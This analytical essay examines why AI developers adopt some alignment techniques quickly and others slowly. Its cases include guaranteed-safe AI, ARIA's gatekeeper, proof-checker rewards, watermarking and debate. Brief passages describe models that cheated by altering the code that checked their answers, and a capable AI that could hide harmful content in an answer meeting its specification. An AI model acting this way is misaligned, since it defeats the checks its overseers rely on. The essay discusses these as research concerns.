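The specification is that the level stays between 0 and 10. The verifier therefore approves an action only if the tank can neither run dry at the highest demand nor overflow at the lowest:

L + u − 3 ≥ 0 and L + u − 1 ≤ 10

At level 9, the AI proposes to add 3 units. The level could reach 11, so the verifier rejects the action. A simple backup controller adds 1 unit instead, which leaves the level between 7 and 9. An acceptable action exists at every level from 0 to 10, so a tank that starts within the limits stays within them as long as the world model is right. The AI could be a neural network of any size, since the verifier checks only its proposals.

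If a water main bursts and demand jumps to 6, the guarantee no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system while it runs, so that the backup can take over when observations contradict the model. That would help if the tank were nearly full, but a nearly empty tank might run dry before the monitor had anything to detect.

Engineers have written world models like this by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. The most ambitious examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, including a medical diagnosis system and an AI that stabilises the climate, are proposals. The paper ranks possible verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read), with strong guarantees starting at level 8. Developers' current red-teaming and evaluations are far lower on the scale.

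The fit checklist gives a different answer for each kind of proof:

| Subject of the proof | New pretraining run? | New human input | New infrastructure | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's calculations | Not if it can simplify an existing model | A specification for the network | Verification tools in the training loop | The original network |
| Output, such as code | No | A specification for each program | A proof checker and a language that supports it | Little, where a specification exists |
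| A system in its surroundings | No | A world model and specification for each setting | A verifier, a monitor and a backup controller | Use outside the modelled settings |

### Whether the world model can be good enough

Andrew Dickson objects that a guarantee about a model isn't a guarantee about the world. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing or about whether a defective transistor would stop the computer. Dickson also argues that predicting the physical world requires detailed measurements of its starting state, which often can't be obtained.

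Ammann replies that a world model can be vague as long as it's correct. The tank's world model gives a range for demand rather than a prediction, and the proof covers the whole range. Engineers call this a sound overapproximation, because the model allows everything that could really happen and some things that couldn't. A wider range makes the guarantee more reliable but rules out more actions. If demand could be anywhere from 0 to 12, no action would be safe at any tank level.

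Her example of a successful simplification is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its designers trained it in simulation and approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three additional springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. The robot is evidence that a crude model can produce good performance, but a safety guarantee needs a proven limit on the model's error, which she acknowledges this approximation lacks.

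Errors also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε for the tank is 1 in 10,000 per minute, the guarantee is 99.4% for an hour, 87% for a day and 36% for a week. Dickson expects useful guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann accepts that this may be true but thinks short periods are often enough. Engineers can verify that the system will remain in a state from which the backup controller can recover, and repeat the check every few moments. This is convincing for a power grid or a tank, but it works less well for actions that no backup can reverse, such as releasing text or a strand of DNA.

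DNA synthesis is the most disputed case. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that synthesis machines should produce only sequences proved safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann suggests proving something simpler. A computer would check whether any protein that a virus could make could interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If none could, the virus couldn't infect anyone. Ammann admits that this check is beyond current capabilities, and it would reject some useful gene therapies. It would also cover only infection, whereas the specification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes toxic chemicals.

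### Specifying harm and paying for the proof

A tank has obvious limits, but harm to people is much harder to define. Dalrymple's 2024 document gives one possible form:

P(someone is harmed when the AI acts, but would not be if it did nothing) < 1/10,000

The inequality is precise, but somebody still has to define "harmed". Dalrymple and colleagues discuss using a measurable substitute, but warn that an AI optimising against the substitute may satisfy it and still cause the harm it stands for. They also consider learning the definition from people's choices, as RLHF does, but several definitions may fit even unlimited data equally well.

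Ammann's main reply is that engineers don't need a complete definition of harm, because in a particular setting they can list the states that the system must never enter. She acknowledges that this makes the method suitable for electricity grids and supply chains but not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. For frontier developers, this limit is a more serious obstacle than anything in the training pipeline. Their main products are chatbots and general-purpose agents, which customers value for handling requests that nobody has modelled in advance. A commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work the approach could cover. In her reply, Ammann gives no figure, but she argues that many narrow systems could together cover a wide area.

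A capable AI might also hide something harmful in an answer that meets the specification. Ammann suggests proving that no other answer meets it. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which would convey at most one bit. But few practical tasks have only one acceptable answer. Countless programs meet the midpoint specification, for example. As a weaker alternative, Ammann proposes limiting how much information the AI's choice among acceptable answers can carry.

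Proofs take a lot of specialised labour, even for fairly simple software. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers could spread this effort over many models. Developers have to repeat safety evaluations for every new model, but they could reuse a specification and a world model. Reuse is plausible for a tank or a grid, where the surroundings change slowly. For a general-purpose agent, each new capability lets it act in settings that the old world model doesn't cover.

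Even one setting can require considerable work. The start-up HASH leads a team studying pharmaceutical supply chains with ARIA's support. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes while identifying where the approach might be useful. Developers of language models don't employ such teams, so they would have to hire experts in every industry they served or leave the work to their customers.

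A proof also has to apply to the system in use. Dickson asks how anyone would know that a machine is the one the proof describes, with no altered circuits or hidden access. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. If regulators or rival companies had to rely on a developer's proofs, the developer might also need to replace some of its hardware.

### Learning the world model with Scientist AI

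Bengio has proposed that an AI should learn the world model from data. He later founded the non-profit LawZero to develop this approach under the name Scientist AI. The system is meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

In the version that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, the AI estimates P(T | D), the probability of each theory T given the data D, rather than committing to the theory that best explains the data. Suppose the data make it 95% likely that demand on the tank never exceeds 3, and 5% likely that the pipes are failing. A proposed action has no chance of emptying the tank in the first case and a 10% chance in the second. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. A system that used only the most likely theory would calculate the risk as zero.

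No computer can do this calculation for every possible theory. Bengio's proposal therefore relies on generative flow networks, neural networks that learn to produce theories in proportion to their probability. The networks' estimates should approach the correct ones with more training, though how quickly is uncertain. People could inspect the theories if the networks had to write them in a readable form.

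This training objective differs from next-token prediction, but Scientist AI might not need its own pretraining run. Ammann's reply outlines a version that could use already trained language models to extract candidate theories from the scientific literature, with a separate system estimating how probable each theory is. Training the whole system from scratch would fit current pipelines about as badly as any proposal can. Neither Ammann nor Dalrymple and colleagues report a working version at the scale of a frontier model, so we don't know how much capability a developer would give up by using it.

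### ARIA's gatekeeper

ARIA has committed £59 million to testing whether guaranteed-safe AI is practical. When the agency launched its Safeguarded AI programme in April 2024, The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported that a "gatekeeper" AI would keep other AI systems within set limits.

Dalrymple, the first programme director, had designed the gatekeeper to use frontier models. Some would be fine-tuned to help experts write world models and specifications, with people auditing every change, and another would be fine-tuned to search for proofs. A third kind would be trained with reinforcement learning to become autonomous systems that were easy to verify. A small, trusted program would check each proof, and only a system that passed would go into use. The design needed no new pretraining run, so it fitted the first part of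 a developer's pipeline well, but it would have changed the later stages because the public would no longer have direct access to the most powerful models.

Dalrymple expected doubts about adoption and organised the programme around them. One part was meant to address the objection that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. A machine-learning part would address the objection that provably safe systems couldn't compete economically, and an applications part the objection that companies would use mainstream AI instead. He hoped most for an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only with quantitative guarantees. In his simplified model of the incentives, countries might agree to this if it took less than 15 years and provided more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. A single company would be unlikely to accept such a loss unless its competitors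 did too, so the plan depended on coordination.

In its June 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA sought an organisation to run the machine-learning part of the programme, for which it had set aside £18 million. By 28 November, ARIA had stopped the selection. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now expected ordinary AI development to soon provide many of the skills he had planned to fund. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have rejected every applicant.

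ARIA next changed the applications part of the programme, dropping a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as supply chains and turning to cybersecurity. The programme had assumed that developers might not make dangerous, dual-use AI openly available, but ARIA concluded that rapid progress had proved this wrong. If anyone can use a powerful model directly, a gatekeeper protects only the people who choose to use the gatekeeper.

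Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. The £18 million went to open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become "less likely", and that the programme would instead help society withstand the effects of powerful AI. The programme's first target is critical software. Dalrymple had suggested starting with a formally verified firewall.

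Poor fit with training pipelines doesn't explain these decisions well. The cancelled machine-learning work consisted mostly of adapting existing models, and ARIA stopped it partly because those models were improving quickly. The gatekeeper lost support because too few governments and companies seemed likely to accept restrictions on how people use AI, a problem that a better training method wouldn't have solved. The surviving work requires the least from AI developers, since its tools can verify software whatever model wrote it.

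### The proof checker as a reward

One part of the agenda fits into post-training almost without changes. In reinforcement learning on code, developers already reward a model when its program passes a set of tests. They could reward it when a proof checker accepts a proof that the program is correct:

reward = 1 if the checker accepts the proof, and 0 otherwise

The training algorithm, the model and the later stages can stay the same. In the midpoint example, a model rewarded for passing tests with small numbers would learn to write (a + b)/2. With the proof checker, it would get no reward until it wrote a version that worked for every permitted pair. ARIA argues that feedback from its tools is much harder to exploit because the model has to prove its code correct in all cases. In the gradient routing experiments on number puzzles, models cheated by changing the code that checked their answers.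 A developer can prevent this by keeping the checker and the specification where the model can't alter them.

The specification is again the remaining weakness, because a model that writes its own could choose one that is trivial to prove, such as "the function returns a whole number". A developer therefore needs a large supply of statements that are worth proving and that the model didn't choose.

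Dalrymple and colleagues describe a method in which one model translates statements from mathematics and computer science papers into formal language, and another tries to prove the translations. Mistranslation is a risk, because a wrong version may be easier to prove than the right one. They therefore accept a translation only if it can be proved and also helps to prove other results, as the original statement does. Successful translations and proofs then become training data for both models.

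Researchers have already had some success with this kind of training. Ammann reports in her reply that models trained on feedback from proof checkers improved from 26% to 63% in a year on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems. The reading list in her 2026 plan includes DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and a *Nature* paper on olympiad-level mathematics, both of which used reinforcement learning.

Developers also have a commercial reason to adopt the method, because it makes models better at mathematics and programming. ARIA plans to open-source its tools and expects frontier companies to want the training tasks. But the reward trains a model to write correct proofs, not to refuse dangerous requests or be honest about anything the checker can't examine.

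Dalrymple and colleagues envisioned a safer version in which the prover would learn only from mathematics and computer science and have little information about the outside world. That version fits existing training pipelines much less well, because frontier models have already been trained on text about nearly everything. A developer would have to pretrain a separate model on restricted text to get the additional protection.

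## Is fit the cause of fast adoption, or do other causes explain it?

A proof checker fits easily into reinforcement learning, and training against one makes a model better at mathematics. If developers adopt the method quickly, the reason could be the easy fit or the better model. Nearly every quickly adopted technique also has more than one possible explanation. Fit probably speeds adoption, but the counterexamples suggest that it matters less than whether a developer has a strong reason to use the technique, such as a better product or a legal duty.

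### Causes that come with fit

A technique may spread because it improves the product, as RLHF did. AE Studio, which does alignment research and wants more public funding for it, argues in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* that the large developers use RLHF because competition requires it, not necessarily because they care much about alignment. Product improvement and fit tend to go together, because a developer that changes only post-training can compare two versions of the same model and soon learn which customers prefer.

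Another possible cause of fast adoption is that the developer invented the technique. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, OpenAI developed deliberative alignment, and Anthropic researchers co-wrote the inoculation prompting paper. All three techniques had lags of five months or less. DPO, from Stanford, and the early pretraining filter, from Cohere, a smaller AI company, had lags of between 8 and 19 months. Researchers inside a company know its pipeline, so they are more likely to invent techniques that fit it. But in-house invention can't be enough for fast adoption. OpenAI researchers also built the weight-sparse models, and Anthropic researchers built SoLU and worked on gradient routing, but neither company is known to have used these in a commercial model.

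Techniques that fit existing pipelines also tend to need little compute, since post-training uses a small share of a developer's compute and a failed experiment there wastes little. But needing little compute isn't enough for fast adoption either. The final version of SoLU needed little, but it didn't make models interpretable enough.

Finally, customers or regulators may want the result a technique produces. A company under that pressure will probably choose a technique it can add in time, which again favours those that fit its training pipeline.

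| Technique | Benefit to the developer | Did the first adopter help invent it? | Low compute cost? | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Better answers | Yes | Yes | Customers |
| Constitutional AI | Fewer human labels | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| DPO | Simpler training | No | Yes | None evident |
| Deliberative alignment | Safer answers without human-written reasoning | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
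| Inoculation prompting | Less learned cheating | Yes | Yes | None evident |
| Pretraining data filtering | Less harmful output | No | Yes | Concern about misuse |

All six techniques needed little compute, and all except RLHF fitted the pipeline of their time well. More cases like these couldn't show whether fit or low compute use caused the fast adoption. Post-hoc interpretability and interpretable architectures are a closer comparison, because they share an aim and some researchers, and only the post-hoc methods have reached a commercial model. But post-hoc methods also don't reduce a model's capability, which could explain their adoption as well as fit could. Better evidence has to come from techniques that spread despite fitting badly, or that fitted well but didn't spread.

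### Rebuilding for more capability

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on a much larger scale than in RLHF, using problems whose answers software can check. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. A common version of the algorithm then subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts score +0.75 and the others score −0.25. The update makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely.

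To adopt large-scale reinforcement learning, a developer could keep its pretrained model, but it needed large collections of checkable problems, software to run untrusted code, and enough chips to generate very long answers throughout training. It also had to reorganise the other training stages. Lambert and Timbers describe DeepSeek's R1 as the model that made large-scale reinforcement learning the centre of the training recipe. DeepSeek first fine-tuned on a small set of examples, then used reinforcement learning to train for reasoning, fine-tuned again on the best of the model's own answers, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

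OpenAI released o1 in preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later, in January 2025. The lag is longer if it starts in March 2022, 30 months before o1, when Zelikman and colleagues published a way to train a model on its own successful reasoning. The benefit was large. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone raised its base model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

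Developers reorganised post-training again in 2026. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a developer trains a separate specialist for each subject, then trains one general model to imitate the relevant specialist on text that the general model writes itself. For each token it writes, the penalty is

log π_student(token) − log π_teacher(token)

If the student gives a token a 50% probability and the teacher gives it 10%, the penalty is log 5, or 1.6. If the teacher gives it 90%, the penalty is −0.6, which rewards the choice. Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2 introduced the method in January 2026. DeepSeek V4 used it in April and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra in June, each with more than ten specialists.

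Lambert and Timbers attribute the change partly to capability, because training on mathematics, coding and agent tasks in a single run eventually improves some skills at the expense of others. They also think the method suits large companies, because separate teams can train the specialists in parallel. Some developers don't use it, including Microsoft with MAI-Thinking-1. Still, Lambert and Timbers think post-training recipes changed more in the past year than in the three years before it, so developers don't seem very reluctant to rebuild that part of the pipeline.

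Pretraining is harder to change, and developers took longer to adopt mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a small component called a router chooses which sub-networks, or experts, process each token. Mistral's Mixtral has eight experts in each layer and uses two for each token, so a token passes through about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters. The model can therefore store more knowledge without a matching increase in computation. But a developer has to pretrain it from scratch, keep the router from overloading a few experts, and move tokens quickly between chips that hold different experts.

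Google researchers described the modern form of the design in January 2017. In February 2024, 85 months later, Google confirmed that Gemini 1.5 used it. Press reports in 2023 said that GPT-4 used it too, but OpenAI didn't confirm them. As with RLHF, part of the delay came before anyone was selling a general-purpose language model. The lag is 44 months if counted from the release of the GPT-3 API in June 2020.

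Mixture-of-experts is therefore evidence that poor fit causes delay even when the benefit of adoption is large. Reasoning training and the specialist method suggest that the delay can be short when the change comes after pretraining. None of the three is an alignment technique, and few alignment techniques increase capability nearly as much. If an interpretable architecture made models much better at mathematics, developers would probably write the training code for it soon.

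### The watermark that OpenAI held back

A text watermark lets someone with a secret key check whether a particular model probably wrote a passage. It is more a safety measure than an alignment technique, because it doesn't change the model's goals. But it fits a developer's pipeline almost perfectly and needs no retraining, so it is a good test of whether fit is enough for fast adoption.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the principle. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and software then makes a random choice. With a watermark, the software calculates the "random" number from the secret key and the few preceding words. Suppose that "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. The key selects one of them here and may select the other in the next sentence, so a reader notices no pattern. Someone with the key can repeat the calculation.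 A person who doesn't know the key would match its selection about half the time. Over 20 such choices, the probability of matching every one by luck is

(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million

Real detectors must handle edited text and unequal probabilities, so they look for more matches than chance would produce instead of a perfect record. They also need text in which the model had enough free choices. After "2 + 2 =", the model has only one sensible answer, so the watermark can't influence what it picks.

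Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a method of this kind in 2022. By August 2024, OpenAI had discussed a text watermark internally for about two years and had been able to release it for about one, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024). An OpenAI source told the newspaper that release was "just a matter of pressing a button" (quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*). By that account, the pipeline did not prevent release.

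Customers may have slowed OpenAI's adoption of text watermarking. A survey the company commissioned found that people worldwide favored a tool to detect AI text by four to one. But almost 30% of the ChatGPT users it surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark, as reported in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026).

OpenAI gave different reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). A user could defeat the watermark by translating the text or rewording it with another model. The watermark might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. Even a low rate of false alarms would add up over a large volume of text. At a rate of 1%, for example, a detector would wrongly flag 10,000 of a million essays written by people. OpenAI also considered AI-generated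 images and audio more dangerous than text, and had prioritised them.

These are reasonable objections, and the public record doesn't show whether they or the survey mattered more. However, OpenAI went ahead with text watermarking in 2026 with many of the same problems unsolved. In its tests of its new watermark, textGrain, on 400-token passages, replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from about 92% to 17%. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, OpenAI still described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

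The law had changed. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make AI-generated text identifiable by machine. Services already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*, which also cites a *Le Monde* report that OpenAI switched on its watermark in November. That was about four years after Aaronson's proposal and more than three years after the watermark was reportedly ready.

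Where the companies apply their watermarks is further evidence that regulation caused the adoption. OpenAI applies its watermark to ChatGPT users only in the EU. Software companies elsewhere can turn it on through the API, but it is off by default. Anthropic also cites the EU law as its reason for watermarking, and it applies its watermark worldwide only because it lacks a durable way to limit it by region. A law that covers every provider also removes much of the commercial risk, since users who dislike watermarks can't easily avoid them by switching to a competitor.

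A loss of capability can't explain the delay. OpenAI found little or no difference in benchmark scores with the watermark on or off. Anthropic reports no loss of quality and a negligible effect on speed.

Google began watermarking answers before the law required it. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings. The *Nature* paper describing this test appeared in October 2024, less than two years after Aaronson made his proposal public. Fit can't explain why one of two companies with similar pipelines waited at least two years longer than the other, since both could easily have used a watermark.

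### Debate

In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, and a judge decides which is more convincing. The developer trains both copies by reinforcement learning, rewarding the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent can point them out, so a person could supervise a model on questions too hard for them to answer alone. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in May 2018.

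Debate looks similar to RLHF on the fit checklist. It changes the source of the reward, so it needs no new pretraining run, but it does need judgements of whole debates and training software that handles two players. Yet no frontier developer appears to have documented using debate to train a deployed model, so its adoption lag was at least 101 months by October 2026.

No developer seems to have published its reasons for not adopting debate, but one may be that it had no immediate use. For most of this period, people could judge a chatbot's answers reasonably well without a debate. Where they couldn't, as in advanced mathematics or programming, developers could often use an automatic check. The evidence that debate works is also limited. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges answered reading questions correctly 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without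 one. Both debaters could see the text, but the judges couldn't. This setup is a useful stand-in for a gap in ability, but lacking a document is different from being unable to understand it. Developers may adopt debate if stronger evidence shows that it works, or if they face a problem they can't solve more easily another way.

### Scoring fit before knowing the outcome

Anyone who knows which techniques succeeded can find reasons to say that they fitted existing pipelines. Reasoning training, for example, reused the reinforcement learning loop that developers had built for RLHF, with a checker in place of the reward model, but it also needed new problem sets, new software and a new order of stages. It could accurately be described as a good fit or a bad one. Someone who believes the fit hypothesis will be tempted to call it a good fit because developers adopted it, and would probably have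 called it a bad one if they hadn't. Similarly, debate's two-player training looks like a more serious obstacle once one knows that nobody has deployed it.

Judging a technique against the pipeline of its own time removes only some of this freedom. A scorer still has to decide which version of the technique to score and how much new software counts as new infrastructure. For example, the GRAM and GRAFT versions of gradient routing would get very different scores.

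Blind scoring would keep the outcome from influencing these decisions. One researcher would select techniques by a rule that ignores adoption, such as every new method for training safer language models at a particular conference. The same researcher would write a short description of each technique, without names, and of a typical pipeline on its publication date. Several engineers would independently answer the four questions on the fit checklist and estimate any loss of capability as a separate item. Other people, who hadn't seen the scores, would search developers' documents for the first use of each technique. The scores would be compared with the search results only after both were complete.

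The checklist would be too vague to test anything if the engineers often disagreed. If they agreed, a statistician could test whether fit still predicted the adoption lag among techniques that reduce capabilities by similar amounts. The method works best for obscure or very recent techniques, because engineers would recognise RLHF even if it were carefully disguised.

### What ten cases can establish

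Suppose that, of ten techniques, developers quickly adopted all six that fit well and none of the four that fit badly. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this favourable to the hypothesis if fit were unrelated to adoption speed.

There are 210 ways to choose which six of the ten techniques are fast:

10! / (6! × 4!) = 210

If fit doesn't matter, all 210 possible choices of six techniques are equally likely. Only one consists of exactly the six that fit, so p = 1/210, or about 0.005. This looks convincing, since researchers often treat a value below 0.05 as evidence against chance.

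Now suppose that one fitting technique was slow after all and one poorly fitting technique was fast. There are six ways to choose the slow one and four ways to choose the fast one, which gives 24 combinations. The perfect split would favour the hypothesis even more, so the test counts it too:

p = (6 × 4 + 1) / 210 = 25/210 ≈ 0.12

Changing two labels made the result about 25 times more likely to occur by chance, and the real cases are at least that uncertain. In the table below, "fast" means a lag under 24 months. The poorly fitting group starts with gradient routing in pretraining, interpretable architectures, verified networks and guaranteed-safe systems.

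| Cases counted | Good fit, adopted fast | Poor fit, adopted fast | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clean split | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0.005 |
| RLHF counted as slow, with its 65 months | 5 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0.02 |
| Also debate and OpenAI's watermark | 5 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 0.07 |
| Also reasoning training, specialist distillation and mixture-of-experts | 5 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 0.21 |

With so few cases, any of several further choices can move even these figures across the usual threshold. If Google's use of a watermark counts as the first deployment, the watermark becomes a fast case and the third row falls to 0.03. If reasoning training dates from 2022 instead of from o1, it becomes a slow case and the last row falls to 0.08. One could also object that the last row mixes capability techniques with safety techniques, which developers adopt for different reasons.

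The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Fisher's test assumes that nobody chose the cases based on their outcomes, but RLHF and DPO are familiar examples because developers adopted them. A fair list would include techniques such as Aligner, a small model that corrects another model's answers without changing that model. AE Studio includes it among ten examples of safety research that also improves performance. Aligner fits existing pipelines about as well as a technique can, but no frontier developer appears to have documented using it.

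Suppose researchers had published 100 techniques that fit well and 20 that fit badly, and developers had quickly adopted only the same six as before, all of which fit well. If six of the 120 techniques were adopted at random, all six would fit well about a third of the time (p = 0.33). These numbers are invented, but developers have probably ignored many well-fitting techniques, and nobody has counted them.

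The test also counts each technique as separate evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the fast adoptions, and most of those techniques modify a stage that RLHF introduced, so the six successes provide less evidence than six unrelated ones would.

### Other technologies

DePaul University's *Attributes of Innovations* summarises five properties that the sociologist Everett Rogers identified as affecting how quickly people adopt an innovation. Compatibility, the closest to fit, is how well the innovation suits adopters' existing values, skills and ways of working. Relative advantage is how much better it is than what it replaces. The others are complexity, how easily people can try it on a small scale, and how easily they can see its results.

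Tornatzky and Klein (1982) combined the findings of 75 articles on the properties of innovations. Compatibility, relative advantage and complexity had the most consistent significant relationships with adoption. The compatibility result covers many kinds of innovation, so it gives the fit hypothesis some independent support. But relative advantage was also related to adoption, so the review gives no reason to expect fit alone to explain it. For an alignment technique, relative advantage would include a better product and could include compliance with the law.

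This research can tell us only a limited amount about language models. Rogers's compatibility is broader than fit because it covers an organisation's values as well as its equipment. It is also often a matter of opinion. *Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior*, a 2014 review, restates the 1982 result in terms of "perceived compatibility". This raises the same circularity problem, since people who have already adopted something may call it compatible because they have grown used to it.

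Computer security offers a more specific comparison. Programs written in C and C++ can write data outside the memory set aside for it. If a program reserves space for eight characters and copies in twelve, the last four may overwrite something else, and an attacker who chooses those four carefully may be able to take control of the program. A defence can check every memory access, but this slows the program down, and some defences don't work with existing code.

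*SoK*, a 2013 paper by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, analysed why stricter defences against these attacks remained unused even though engineers had known about the problem for more than 30 years. A defence had to meet many requirements before people would deploy it widely, and the paper singled out performance. Experience showed, they wrote, that "only solutions whose overhead is in reasonable bounds get deployed."

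That finding suggests that loss of capability, more than poor fit, is the main obstacle to adoption, although strict memory defences often had both problems. If so, weight-sparse models would be hard to get adopted because they need enormous compute, while selective gradient masking would face much less difficulty. Choosing safety measures by how easily developers can accept them may also be dangerous, since Szekeres and colleagues found that attackers could defeat every protection then in use.

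## Do past lags understate the time to payoff for poorly fitting agendas?

Past lags almost certainly understate the time to payoff for poorly fitting agendas, though nobody can say by how much. The shortest recorded lags are for techniques that fitted well, took little compute and gave developers something they wanted. Gradient routing in pretraining, interpretable architectures and guaranteed-safe designs each lack at least one of these advantages. The recorded lags also leave out most of the research. Poorly fitting techniques are few and new, so they provide only a weak basis for estimating how much longer their payoff will take, and some may never reach a deployed model.

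### The parts of time to payoff

Time to payoff has four parts:

time to payoff = research + integration + wait for a training run + deployment

The research phase ends when a method works well enough to use, but its starting date is partly a matter of choice. Bell Laboratories built a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but scientists had known since the late 1870s that light could produce electricity in selenium. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) counts solar power from 1954. Counting from the selenium discovery would add about 75 years. RLHF's starting date is similarly ambiguous, with defensible choices ranging from 2011 to 2020.

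Integration means getting the method to work in a developer's own pipeline. In the LessWrong post *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, johnswentworth (2022) estimated that a team could implement, test and deploy the best current alignment idea in about 18 months, and probably in under six. He reasoned that competent teams finish complicated software within 18 months unless they run into unsolved research problems. The estimate looks about right for Constitutional AI and inoculation prompting, which took five months or less. It doesn't apply to weight-sparse models, because scaling them up is an unsolved research problem.

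A post-training technique can join the next fine-tuning run, but a pretraining technique has to wait for a new base model. If a developer began a major pretraining run every 12 months (an invented interval), a technique that became ready at a random time would wait six months on average, and one that just missed a run would wait a year. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the length of training runs is also growing by a factor of about 1.4 each year. On that trend, frontier runs would last a year by about 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036. A developer might then need another year after the run began to learn whether the technique had worked at full scale.

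Deployment covers the testing and release of the finished model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. A model with an unfamiliar architecture would probably need more of this work, since people would have little experience of how it fails.

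How many of these parts an adoption lag includes depends on who publishes the technique, and when:

| Part of time to payoff | Outsiders publish first, as with DPO | The developer publishes around launch, as with deliberative alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Research before publication | Left out | Left out |
| Further research to make it work at scale | Counted | Left out |
| Integration | Counted | Left out |
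| Wait for a training run | Counted | Left out |
| Deployment | Counted | Mostly left out |

Adoption lags also leave out the earlier work that a technique builds on. DPO and Constitutional AI both relied on earlier work on RLHF. Measured from the 2017 paper on human preferences, DPO's lag to Llama 3 is 85 months instead of 14, and Constitutional AI's lag to Claude is 69 months instead of three. These longer figures overstate the time to payoff, because RLHF had already improved deployed models before either technique was adopted. But somebody who starts an agenda with no predecessor has to do the equivalent of that earlier work first.

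Measuring from a late starting point can miss much of a technology's delay, as data from Gross and colleagues show. They followed 13 technologies from the first laboratory prototype to widespread use, which they defined as 20% of the technology's peak. The median was 32 years. Products that replaced something similar, such as flat-screen televisions, took 27 years, while products that needed an entirely new market, such as the video recorder, took 35.5. Most of the difference arose before launch. The median time to reach the market was 21 years for products that needed a new market and 10 for replacements, while the median time from launch to widespread use was 16.5 years and 15 years, respectively. A study that started at launch would therefore have found almost no disadvantage for products that needed a new market. The two groups contain only four and five products, so the exact gap means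 little. An alignment technique's first public description usually comes at some point before its market launch, so an adoption lag measured from that description captures an unknown share of any such difference.

### Successes, unfinished cases and borrowed averages

A list of adopted techniques leaves out those that developers tried and rejected, and those that their inventors abandoned, as Anthropic's researchers did with SoLU. An average lag calculated from the list therefore covers only successes, which introduces survivorship bias. The 32-year figure from Gross and colleagues has the same limitation because they deliberately excluded failed technologies.

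In medical research, measuring lags only for successes can leave out many promising discoveries. According to *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis found that only 25% of prominent basic discoveries with clear medical potential had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. For discoveries that did lead to treatments, the median time to the first highly cited human study was 24 years. Someone who saw only that median might assume that every promising discovery eventually leads to a treatment.

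Leaving out techniques that haven't been adopted yet causes a different error. Long lags are the most likely to be unfinished, so the remaining sample makes lags look too short. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) lists an Australian study of the time from ethics approval to publication. The upper figure was 5.7 years for studies with positive results and infinity for those with negative or inconclusive results, presumably because too many of the latter had never been published.

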